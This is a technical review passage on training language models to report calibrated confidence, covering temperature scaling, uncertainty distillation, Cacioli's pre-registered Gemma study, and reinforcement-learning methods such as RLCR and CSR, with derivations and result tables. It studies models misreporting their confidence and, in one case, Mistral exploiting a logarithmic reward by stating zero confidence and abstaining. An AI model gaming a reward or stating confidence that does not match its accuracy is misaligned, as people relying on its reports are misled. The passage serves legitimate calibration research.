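The fixed temperatures are 0.5 and 1.0, which earlier work used. Lamb and colleagues attribute the smaller errors mostly to 0.5, which doesn't fit well with best temperatures above 1, so the table lists the two errors by size, and it would be unwise to read a trend into them. The fitted temperature beats both on five of the six combinations without a passage, often by a wide margin. It makes calibration slightly worse on SQuAD, where the models answer about 95% of the questions correctly and had little error to remove.

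Temperature makes the model's next-token probabilities flatter or sharper without changing how the tokens are ranked at a given step. If adjusting it removes most of the error, then much of the error was in the sharpness of the distribution, and the models' ranking of tokens was still informative. All the fitted temperatures in the table are above 1, so the original distributions were too sharp, which agrees with the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models. However, Lamb and colleagues did not fit temperatures for base versions of the same models, so their results can't show that instruction tuning caused the sharpening.

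The fitted temperature also improved ranking. On SQuAD, the AUROC of Qwen's semantic entropy was 0.569 and 0.666 at the fixed temperatures and 0.780 at the fitted one. Rescaling the finished confidence values could not have produced this gain, because it would leave their order unchanged. The gain probably arises because all ten samples often agree at lower temperatures, so firm and shaky answers both get 100% confidence, while flatter sampling makes the samples for shaky answers disagree. Part of the gain may arise because the temperature also affects which answer wins the vote, and so which questions count as correct.

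Even after the repair, Qwen's error on Natural Questions was 15.5 points. The best temperature also varied by dataset. For Llama, it was 1.26 on one set of factual questions and 2.00 on another. Someone therefore has to fit the temperature for each kind of question, which is a simple form of lookup.

More flexible corrections did worse. One of them, adaptive temperature scaling, adds a small network that sets a separate temperature for each token. On Natural Questions it left Llama with an error of 0.149, against 0.057 for the single temperature. Its training loss often fell almost to zero, and Lamb and colleagues argue that this came from fitting punctuation and other filler, which make up much of the text and carry little meaning. This shows that a flexible method can reduce its token loss on a training set without becoming calibrated over meanings. The same could happen with a LoRA adapter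 trained on a few thousand confidence labels, since it is also flexible. The result is consistent with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which concerns loss on new questions.

A very small change in how a model states its confidence can also greatly reduce its calibration error. For example, the model could learn to print "60%" wherever it used to print "90%", which would leave its AUROC unchanged.

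## Experiments with supervised fine-tuning on confidence targets

Experiments in which training improved the ranking of answers by confidence, as well as calibration, are the most informative about what the model learned. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to predict confidence labels, so the results depend heavily on how those labels are computed. Some researchers compute them from how often a model's sampled answers agree with each other, and others from how often the samples are correct. The choice matters most when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because agreement is then 100% and accuracy is 0%.

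### How uncertainty distillation works

Hager and colleagues first take questions whose answers they know and sample 100 answers to each question (1,000 in the paper's first version). They then merge equivalent answers by converting them to a standard form, and record the share $f$ of samples that give each distinct answer.

A share of 0.7 does not mean that the answer has a 70% chance of being right. The second step estimates that chance by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function $c$ that minimizes

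$$\sum_i \bigl(c(f_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

over the sampled answers, where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose that answers with a share of 0.6 are right half the time, and that an equal number of answers with a share of 0.7 are right only 40% of the time. The function may not fall, so it gives both groups 45%. The regression can change the numbers or merge neighbouring ones, but it never ranks an answer with a smaller share above one with a larger share.

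In the third step, Hager and colleagues convert each probability into one of five confidence phrases, each covering a range of 20 percentage points, and fine-tune the model on the labelled answers. They keep the right answers and limit the wrong ones to two per question for T5, an older family of small Google models, and one per question for Llama and Ministral. The trained model then gives an answer and a confidence phrase in a single pass. Most of the computation happens before training. For SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, sampling took 350 GPU-hours, while each fine-tuning run took about three hours on two GPUs.

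### Why the trained model beats the sampled signal

On SocialIQA, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.784 after this training, while the semantic clustering baseline, which uses semantic confidence itself, reached 0.601. This is surprising because the training labels come from counting samples, so a model that had learned to report its own semantic confidence perfectly should do only about as well as the baseline.

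The calibration step probably accounts for a good part of the gap. When Hager and colleagues trained the same model on labels without isotonic regression, its AUROC was only 0.680. The regression can't reverse the order of any two answers, so the loss most likely comes from having just five phrases. An overconfident model gives most of its answers shares above 0.8, and without the regression all of those get "very high confidence". The regression might turn shares of 0.85, 0.95 and 1 into probabilities of 45%, 65% and 85%, which have three different phrases, so the training text would distinguish those answers.

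Results for the smaller models fit this account. Their shares already matched their accuracy well, so the regression had little to spread out and made almost no difference. T5-base, trained on SQuAD's reading-comprehension questions, had an AUROC of 0.804 with the regression and 0.800 without it. Instruct-T5, which Hager and colleagues instruction-tuned themselves to keep the test tasks out of its training data, had 0.751 either way.

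The same coarse ranges may have lowered the clustering baseline's AUROC. In the first version of the paper, Hager and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question, grouped them with an entailment classifier, and sorted the resulting shares into the confidence bins before computing AUROC. They did not rescale these shares, so an overconfident model would have put most answers in the top bin, where they tie. If the SocialIQA baseline worked the same way, comparing 0.680 with 0.601 is fairer than comparing 0.784 with 0.601.

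That still leaves a gap of 0.08. The trained model may do better because it has seen thousands of labels, each a noisy estimate from samples, and learned to predict the typical label for each kind of question and answer. This averages out noise that a fresh set of 20 samples would still contain. But under the lookup explanation, the model also learns the typical label for each kind of question, so beating the sampled signal is not evidence that a model has learned to report its distribution of answers. It could be evidence that the model has added question-side information to that distribution.

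The two methods scored closer together on the earlier models. Instruct-T5 reached an AUROC of 0.751 after distillation and 0.708 with clustering, and FLAN-T5, Google's own instruction-tuned version, reached 0.873 and 0.868. But the two methods gave different answers to the same questions. FLAN-T5 was right on 61.4% of them after distillation and 34.6% with clustering, while Instruct-T5 was right on 44.9% after distillation and 65% with clustering. Each AUROC therefore measures how well a method separates right from wrong in a different set of answers, so small differences between AUROCs mean little.

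Google had trained FLAN-T5 on the tasks used in this experiment, including some of the questions that Hager and colleagues used to make the confidence labels. On this model, the probability of the answer string did slightly better than distillation, with an AUROC of 0.892 against 0.873. Distillation did better on the two models that had not been trained on these tasks, with 0.805 against 0.771 for T5-base and 0.751 against 0.667 for Instruct-T5. The calibration step also lowered distillation's AUROC on FLAN-T5, from 0.883 to 0.873. A model may give a memorized answer in nearly every sample, so labels made from questions it has already seen partly reflect memorization. The differences on FLAN-T5 are small, but the problem matters in practice because few outsiders know which questions a released model was trained on.

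### Whether the labels are semantic

The claim that the method teaches semantic confidence depends on merging equivalent answers, but a multiple-choice question has no differently worded answers to merge. Every sample that chooses option B consists of the same letter, so the model's semantic confidence in B is the probability of the token "B". The network computes the exact probability when it writes the letter, and 100 samples estimate it with a typical error of about 5 percentage points. A model could therefore predict its labels well by learning to recognize whether the distribution over one token was sharp or flat, which would be a kind of readout of a lexical quantity.

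SocialIQA and MMLU, the two main benchmarks in the later version of the paper, are multiple choice. The first version used 15 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks whose answers were at most two words long. Nine were multiple choice, and two more had a fixed list of answers such as "true" and "false". SQuAD comes closer to testing semantic uncertainty because the model writes its answer freely, but the answers are short phrases copied from a passage and rarely vary in wording.

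Hager and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In the first version they report that semantic and lexical uncertainty correlate well on short answers, and they leave for future work the tasks on which the lexical baseline fails. Those tasks are what matter for the claim, because the most common string and the most common meaning can have very different shares there. Training two otherwise identical copies of a model, one on string shares and the other on shares merged by meaning, would show whether merging affects what the model learns. This test would not work on multiple-choice questions, where both copies would get identical labels.

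Reference answers also shape the training text. The regression curve uses them, but the same curve applies to all questions, so two answers with the same share get the same phrase even if only one is right. Wrong answers, however, are selected separately for each question. If 40 of a model's 100 answers to a question are right and the other 60 are spread over eight wrong answers, the training set contains the right answer and only one or two of the wrong ones. The model therefore trains on a more accurate set of answers than it would have sampled, with phrases computed from the original samples.

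The most informative experiment on those wrong answers used T5-base. Its AUROC was 0.707 when Hager and colleagues trained it on right answers only, and 0.805 when they added two wrong answers for each right one. In the larger training set, the same question appears with several answers, often followed by different confidence phrases, such as a lower one after "Sydney" than after "Canberra". The question alone isn't enough to predict all of those phrases, so the model can fit them better by also using the answer. The higher AUROC suggests that it learned to do this.

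This is decent evidence against the purest form of the lookup explanation, in which confidence depends on the question alone. It is weaker evidence against the distribution explanation, because the probability of the string the model has just written would also differ between "Canberra" and "Sydney". The gain was smaller for Instruct-T5, from 0.723 to 0.751, and almost zero for FLAN-T5, from 0.868 to 0.873.

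Adding the wrong answers lowered T5-base's accuracy from 79.1% to 71.1% and Instruct-T5's from 52.9% to 44.9%. Hager and colleagues suspect a trade-off between a model's accuracy and its ability to predict its own confidence, although some of the drop may come from their training settings.

The labels also become outdated if training changes the model's accuracy, because they describe the model as it was before training. Instruct-T5 answered 38.7% of the questions correctly before distillation and 44.9% afterwards, and answers that it marked "very low confidence" were right more than 20% of the time. Hager and colleagues attribute this mismatch to outdated labels. Supervised training on fixed labels rewards a model for reporting its earlier distribution, so accurately reporting its current one would increase the loss wherever the two differ.

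### A pre-registered failure and its rescue

Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B used fewer samples and counted them differently. He drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions at a temperature of 0.7, checked each against the reference answer, and converted the number correct into a percentage: 5% for none, 15% for one, and so on up to 90% for nine and 95% for ten. The training text paired the model's most frequent answer with this percentage. He publicly registered the protocol and the criteria for success before collecting any evaluation data.

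The registered protocol included a filter that kept only the questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, since training on wrong answers might make the model worse. The filter removed 893 of the 2,000 questions.

The training failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the share of answers with near-maximum confidence rose from 97.7% to 98.4%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped after this result.

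Cacioli traced the failure to the labels. Gemma had answered 963 of the questions correctly in all ten samples, 729 in none, and 308 in some. All 963 in the first group passed the filter and were labeled "95%", and they made up 87% of the 1,107 questions that remained. A model can get a low loss on such a set by printing "95%" whatever the question. Cacioli calls this a label-entropy collapse, in which the labels vary so little that they contain almost no information about when to be unsure. The low score of Llama-3B without isotonic regression may be a milder case of the same problem.

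Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions with the same settings, and AUROC rose to 0.774. This result is exploratory, because he chose the change after seeing the filtered run fail, and it comes from one model and one random seed. He estimates the gain at 0.168, with a 95% interval from 0.132 to 0.203, but the two AUROCs he reports differ by 0.220, which lies outside the interval. He does not explain the discrepancy, though the improvement is large by either figure.

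Of the trained model's 1,000 test answers, 494 got "5%" and 498 got "95%". For a confidence with two levels, AUROC reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + H - F}{2}$$

where $H$ is the share of right answers that got the high level and $F$ is the share of wrong answers that did. From the accuracies at the two levels, $H$ comes to about 0.777 and $F$ to about 0.229, which gives 0.774. In plainer terms, the model learned to sort its answers into right and wrong, and it succeeds a little over three times in four. This isn't surprising when 85% of the training labels were at one extreme or the other. But it means the experiment can't show whether Gemma distinguishes a split of 0.7 to 0.3 from one of 0.9 to 0.1, since the model has almost never learned to print anything in between.

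For comparison, the entropy of the original model's first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701. The trained model did better, so it must have learned to do more than express that entropy in words. It could have used a richer internal signal or learned which trivia questions are hard.

The copy of Gemma fine-tuned on shuffled confidence targets had an AUROC of 0.501. This rules out format learning, but Gemma could still have learned to match confidence to topic rather than to assess its own uncertainty. Cacioli acknowledges that Gemma may have picked up surface features of the questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. Both groups are large, so Gemma could do most of the task by recognizing which group a question belongs to.

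One test that takes little compute would be to train a different model of similar size on the same 2,000 questions and Gemma's labels, then have it predict Gemma's successes from the question text alone. If it also reached about 0.77, Gemma's result would not require access to its internal state. If it reached only 0.65, most of Gemma's ranking ability would have to come from something the other model lacks.

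### What the accuracy loss means

After the rescue, Gemma answered 49.7% of the test questions correctly, 7.5 points fewer than before. The fine-tuning settings, which Cacioli had fixed in advance without tuning them, are a more likely cause than the wrong answers in the unfiltered set, because the filtered run lost 7.6 points even though its training text contained mostly right answers.

Whatever its cause, the loss complicates the claim that training improved the model's judgement of its own answers, because the answers changed too. The unfiltered set contains hundreds of examples that pair a wrong answer with a confidence of 5%. A model could learn from these to respond to questions that look hard with a plausible guess and low confidence. Its guesses would then be easier to classify than the original model's errors. Cacioli points out that the shuffled copy trained on the same answers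 and gained nothing, so a change in the answers can't be enough. But the shuffled copy also had no chance to learn a pattern that links answers to confidence. He proposes a cleaner design, in which the model learns to reproduce the original model's answer word for word and then add a confidence.

### Counting right answers is not counting agreement

Cacioli's labels are based on how many of the model's ten sampled answers match the reference answer, not on how much the samples agree with each other. Cacioli nonetheless describes them as measures of self-consistency, taken from the model's own samples and not from an outside source of correct answers. If Gemma wrongly answers "Sydney" all ten times, its semantic entropy is 0 and its semantic confidence is 1, but the label is 5% because no answer matches the reference. If it names ten different wrong cities, its entropy is as high as ten samples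 allow, and the label is still 5%.

This also explains why the signal from ten samples had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions, as Cacioli reports. A measure of agreement could hardly score that high, since it would give high confidence to every error that the model repeats consistently. The count of correct samples can, because it already includes the results of checking ten answers to the same question, and a model that got a question right ten times will probably get it right again.

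The trained model should not be judged by how much of the 0.999 it keeps, because nobody could use the sampled signal on a question whose answer they didn't know. Cacioli divides 0.774 by 0.999 to calculate that the model recovers about 77.5% of that signal's discrimination. An uninformative signal already scores 0.5, so it is fairer to subtract 0.5 from both scores before dividing, which gives 55%.

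The choice of label also bears on the three explanations. When a model repeats one wrong answer, its probability is concentrated on one meaning, so it would print "95%" if it reported this spread. Training on correctness pushes it to print "5%" instead. If it learns to do this, it must be using something other than the spread, perhaps a separate correctness signal or the apparent difficulty of the question. If the trained Gemma gave high confidence to most of its consistent errors, that would suggest its confidence follows the spread, even though the labels train against this. Splitting the 729 questions it always got wrong into consistent and scattered errors would show which is the case, but Cacioli does not report that split.

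### Two earlier targets

Researchers had tried both ends of this range in 2024, with models that are now old. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, did not compare samples at all. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 models answer a question and then showed each model its own answer, along with some worked examples, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The confidence was

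$$C = \frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{true}) + p(\text{false})}$$

They corrected this number with isotonic regression on 1,000 to 2,000 labelled questions, then converted it to a phrase such as "highly likely" or "I doubt" using a survey of how people understand such words. They fine-tuned the model to produce the answer and phrase together, which removed the need for a second query.

This target differs from the one that Lin and colleagues used for GPT-3 in 2022. As Chaudhry and colleagues note, the earlier label for each question was the model's average score on that question's mathematical sub-task. Training on such labels doesn't reward a model for distinguishing between questions within a sub-task. Self-evaluation produces a separate label for each answer, but that label may not reflect knowledge of the answer, because a model may judge "true or false?" partly by the topic.

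The trained Gemini models stated well-calibrated confidence on held-out questions from two factual datasets, TriviaQA and AmbigQA. This held for both model sizes and for both pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions. The evaluation used ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, so it gives little evidence of how well the models ranked their answers. Chaudhry and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of the training because the original self-evaluations on it were too poor to make useful labels, even after correction.

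They found that keeping only the right answers in the training set made no significant difference. This need not contradict Cacioli's finding. A model can doubt an answer that happens to be right, so the right answers in their training set still had a range of confidence labels. They also capped the number of examples at each confidence level to keep the set balanced. Gemma's labels had no such range among the questions that passed the filter. A training set seems to need enough examples of low confidence, which can come from right answers as well as wrong ones.

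Chaudhry and colleagues also varied where the phrase goes. Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer and worse when it came before or inside it. This might suggest that the model bases the phrase partly on its answer, since a model that used only the question could produce the phrase equally well in any position. But the result also fits the explanation Chaudhry and colleagues propose, which is that once a model has written "it is unlikely that", the phrase influences which answer it goes on to give.

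Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used agreement among a model's sampled answers, without checking whether the answers were right. Their models learned to say "I don't know" instead of stating a percentage. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes such training as dividing questions into two groups and fine-tuning the model to answer one group and abstain on the other. R-Tuning, an older method, puts a question in the first group if the model answers it correctly. A variant instead uses entropy over answers grouped by wording, and Tjandra and colleagues use semantic entropy, which is computed from the share of samples in each cluster of answers with the same meaning.

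Dividing the questions requires no reference answers, which Tjandra and colleagues present as the main advantage. But the training text for the first group still includes reference answers in the general recipe that *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* gives.

Tjandra and colleagues scored models on a combination of how many questions they attempted and how many they got right. For both short and long answers, models trained on semantic entropy did as well as or better than those trained on correctness or ordinary entropy. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing a semantic label with a lexical one, and it shows that grouping by meaning can divide the questions more usefully. The trained models could still have learned only which kinds of question fall on each side. A yes-or-no decision about answering also gives even less information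 about the spread of meanings than Gemma's two percentages do. Tjandra and colleagues did not test semantic entropy for calibration, which they left to future work.

### What each target contains

The five targets give many questions the same label, because models tend to be right when their samples agree. The targets differ on questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, so those questions are the best test of what the model has learned. If researchers trained one copy of a model on agreement and another on correctness, the distribution explanation predicts that the first copy would learn its labels more easily and stay confident in those wrong answers. If both copies had similar confidence on those questions, they would not have learned the distinction between the labels, most likely because both relied on a common cue such as apparent difficulty.

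| Study | How the target is computed | What it contains | Label when ten samples give the same wrong answer | Label when ten samples give ten different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The model's average score on the question's sub-task | Accuracy, averaged over a type of question | The sub-task average | The sub-task average |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | The model's own true-or-false judgement of one answer, corrected with labelled questions | Neither directly: a self-evaluation, rescaled to match accuracy | Depends on the judgement, and may well be high | Depends on the judgement of each answer |
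| Tjandra and colleagues | Semantic entropy of the samples | Agreement | Answer the question | "I don't know" |
| Hager and colleagues | The answer's share of the samples, corrected with labelled questions | Both: agreement for each answer, and accuracy through one curve for all answers | The highest phrase on the curve, if the answer stays in the training set | A low phrase |
| Cacioli | The number of right answers among ten samples | Accuracy | 5% | 5% |

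## Experiments with reinforcement learning on confidence and agreement

The labels in supervised fine-tuning describe the model as it was before training. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring what the current model writes. For each question, the program samples several responses, called rollouts, gives each a reward, and adjusts the weights to make those with higher rewards more likely. Most experiments in this area use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the question's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the question's rewards. A rollout therefore becomes more likely only if its reward is above the average for its question.

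### Why a right-or-wrong reward leaves confidence alone

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence does not affect this reward, so a model gets the same reward for printing "100%" after every answer as for reporting its confidence accurately.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The trained model answered 63.0% of questions correctly, and when asked for its confidence, it had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same ECE and AUROC, because its confidence would be 37 points too high and every right answer would tie with every wrong one.

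This kind of reward can also distort token probabilities. Suppose a model judges whether an answer is correct and earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the model says "yes" with probability $s$, its expected reward is $sp + (1-s)(1-p)$. For $p = 0.7$ this equals $0.3 + 0.4s$, which is highest when the model always says "yes". Cross-entropy loss is lowest at $s = 0.7$, which is why the calibration argument of Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't extend to reward training.

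In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the two kinds of training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the same questions and 1,600 training steps for each. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen label or, for open questions, to "yes" when judging its own answer, rather than as a number the model stated.

| Training | Average accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
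|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and preference optimization both lowered ECE, and only preference optimization lowered AUROC, so Xie and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that both methods degrade confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what a first round would do. GRPO left the probabilities far too extreme. When the researchers sorted the answers to one set of yes-or-no questions into ten bins by confidence, the top nine bins all had an average confidence of 1.000, although their accuracy ranged from 72% to 99%.

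Supervised fine-tuning clearly did better, but the model had trained on up to 5,000 examples from each kind of task it was tested on. It could have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, so the gain in AUROC fits the lookup explanation as well as the readout explanation.

### How a scoring rule pays for honesty

Damani and colleagues correct the reward by adding a penalty for misstated confidence. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and $0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

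$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns an average reward of 0.49, while stating 90% earns 0.45 and stating 100% earns 0.40. The average reward is always highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. That reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

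The second property does not hold for every scoring rule that rewards accurate confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that states its true probability of being correct, $p$, would receive an expected reward of $p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65. It could instead receive 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore require the scoring rule to be bounded.

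Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, reward only the confidence in an answer that the model has already given. They point out that supervised training needs an artificial target because nobody can observe the true probability that an answer is right. A reward needs only the outcome. As Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, describe it, the reward uses the logarithmic rule with extreme values clipped. Leaving out the clipping,

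$$R = Y \ln q + (1 - Y)\ln(1 - q)$$

This also has its highest expected value at $q = p$. At $p = 0.7$, the expected value is about $-0.61$ for stating 70% and about $-0.76$ for stating 90%.

Because this reward has no term for correctness, it's safest when the answer is already fixed. Yu and colleagues instead had the model write its answer and confidence together. Mistral-7B trained this way stated 0 confidence on 47.2% of HotpotQA questions and declined to answer 34.5% of them. A wrong answer or refusal with 0 confidence earns the best score under this rule, so the abstentions are consistent with the reward.

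### What the best possible confidence leaves open

Both rewards favour stating the probability that an answer is right, but that probability depends on what the model can use to predict whether it is right. Damani and colleagues note that an answer, once given, is either right or wrong, and any probability in between reflects limited information or computation.

The topic-only model could not do better than printing "90%" after every geography answer. Separating those answers into the 95% and 70% groups from the earlier example would lower its average Brier penalty from 0.090 to 0.080. Finer distinctions therefore increase the reward, though only by 0.01 per answer here. The increase is the same whether the model bases them on rare names in the question, an internal correctness signal or the spread of its possible answers.

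In the main RLCR experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA examples. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, in equal proportions. A model can therefore predict many of its errors by noticing that evidence is missing, which anyone reading the prompt could also do.

On this dataset, RLCR's clearest advantage over the alternatives was calibration. It lowered ECE to 0.03 and kept accuracy at 62.1%. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, was 0.69. The token probabilities of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward reached 0.72, although they were badly calibrated. A separate model trained to judge that model's answers reached 0.66, only slightly below RLCR.

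On six other datasets, RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for two versions of the separate judge and 0.60 for token probabilities. This is better evidence that RLCR learned more than to detect missing paragraphs. But its ECE rose to 0.21, so its stated confidence no longer matched its accuracy.

### Confidence that settles on a few values

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and for most wrong answers it stated one of a few high values.

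Wang and colleagues show why this is hard to correct. If a model prints confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that value earns $u_i$ on average, and the average over all values is $J$, then the gradient for the value's score before the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model prints "95%" with probability 0.98 and "30%" with probability 0.02. The gradient towards "30%" is about 0.008. If the model printed each number half the time, the gradient would be about 0.106, or 13 times as large. The formula does not describe a network's training exactly, because a network shares its weights across questions, but it explains why good confidence values can remain rare even when they earn a higher reward on average.

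During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B kept giving few distinct confidence values per question. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy differed by 39.1% between two mathematics benchmarks, while its mean confidence differed by only 9.7%. However, average AUROC across the mathematics test sets was 0.824 after RLCR, compared with 0.719 for the original model. This suggests that RLCR taught the model something about which answers were right, even though AUROC did not rise during training.

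Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and set each response's confidence target to the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 35 of the 50 are right, the target is 85% for a right response and 35% for a wrong one. The model can predict the success rate from the question alone, but it needs information about the response to predict whether that response is right.

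The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. Such extreme labels can lead a model to print mostly extreme confidence values, as Cacioli's trained Gemma did when it almost always printed 5% or 95%. The loss covers the reasoning and answer only when the response is right, so the model learns low confidence from wrong responses without learning to imitate their reasoning.

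| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

All training used mathematics questions. After CalibSFT alone, the model's confidence on other subjects was less extreme but ranked answers worse than before. This would be expected if the model had partly learned cues specific to mathematics. Adding RLCR raised the AUROC on other subjects above its original level. Starting from CalibSFT improved both measures for all five reinforcement learning methods studied, including Rewarding Doubt. Reward training seems to have taught the model a more general signal than supervised training did, though general signs of difficulty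 could also transfer across subjects.

### Stated confidence within groups of equivalent answers

Yu and colleagues tested whether a model trained with RLCR states similar confidence for answers that mean the same thing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLCR and sampled eight responses to each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They then used GPT-4.1 nano to group the answers by meaning and measured how much the stated confidence varied within each group.

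The model's stated confidence varied widely, even in groups where many samples agreed, and did not track the level of agreement. On one question, three responses gave the same correct answer, "Take It Easy", with different confidence values. Yu and colleagues conclude that methods like RLCR calibrate how a model reports confidence, not its underlying uncertainty over meanings.

This model's confidence had no link with agreement, which is evidence against the distribution explanation. The variation within groups is harder to interpret because sampling also affects the number. Yu and colleagues found that even after a single fixed answer, several confidence values had substantial probability. A model could therefore assign the same probabilities after every wording and still print different numbers. Averaging over the possible numbers for each response would separate this noise from a real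 effect of wording. If the model simply looked up its confidence from the question, it would also give all eight responses the same confidence, so the variation does not favour that explanation either.

RLCR penalizes such noise, but only weakly. If the stated confidence for one answer has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variation lowers the expected reward by 0.01. Damani and colleagues report that their training reduced the variation in confidence across reasoning chains that reached the same answer. The two findings are compatible, since much variation can remain after a reduction, and the experiments used different models. Yu and colleagues also trained RLCR with passages in the prompt and evaluated it without them, which may have made its confidence less stable.

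Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence varied too little, while Yu and colleagues found that it varied too much among equivalent answers. Both results would occur if a model switched between a few numbers for reasons unrelated to correctness. In four sample questions from Yu and colleagues, the RLCR model gives 62% confidence after both right answers, and 52% and 62% after the two wrong ones.

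### Rewarding agreement among the answers

Yu and colleagues' alternative, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), trains the model so that its right answers agree with each other and its wrong answers do not. The amount of agreement among sampled answers can then serve as the confidence, so the model does not have to state a number.

For each question, the program draws $K = 8$ rollouts. Let $Y_j$ be 1 if rollout $j$ is right, and let $s_{ji}$ be 1 if rollouts $j$ and $i$ mean the same. The pairwise reward is

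$$r_j = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{CE}(s_{ji}, Y_j)$$

where CE is binary cross-entropy, with $s_{ji}$ kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the logarithm stays finite. Each pair can take only two values, one when $s_{ji}$ equals $Y_j$ and a lower one when it doesn't, so the reward just counts matches. If $a_j$ is the share of the other rollouts that agree with rollout $j$, then after rescaling to run from 0 to 1,

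$$r_j = Y_j a_j + (1 - Y_j)(1 - a_j)$$

A right answer earns its rate of agreement, and a wrong answer earns its rate of disagreement. Averaged over the group, the reward becomes

$$\bar r = \alpha\,\bar a_{\text{right}} + (1 - \alpha)(1 - \bar a_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of right answers, and $\bar a_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average agreement rates of the right and wrong answers. A group with no right answers can get the maximum reward if all its answers differ. Yu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary correctness reward, and the total is $Y_j + \lambda r_j$. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

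Suppose the model answers the question about Australia's capital eight times:

| Answer | Times sampled | Agreement reward | Total at λ = 0.8 | Total at λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.29 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| Sydney | 4 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Group average | | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Canberra is the correct answer but has the lowest agreement reward, because only two of the other seven answers match it. Without the correctness term, training would make Canberra less likely. With the term, Canberra scores highest and training makes Sydney less likely. Melbourne is also wrong, but it scores just above average at first and well above average by the end, so training makes it more likely.

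### How much CSR improves calibration and ranking

Yu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions. They evaluated the models without passages on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Training | Source of confidence | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE, AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B: ECE, AUROC | Mistral-7B: ECE, AUROC |
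|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 samples | 0.173, 0.747 | 0.259, 0.788 | 0.201, 0.743 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 16 samples | 0.186, 0.767 | 0.258, 0.782 | 0.206, 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Stated number | 0.197, 0.777 | 0.122, 0.760 | 0.133, 0.802 |
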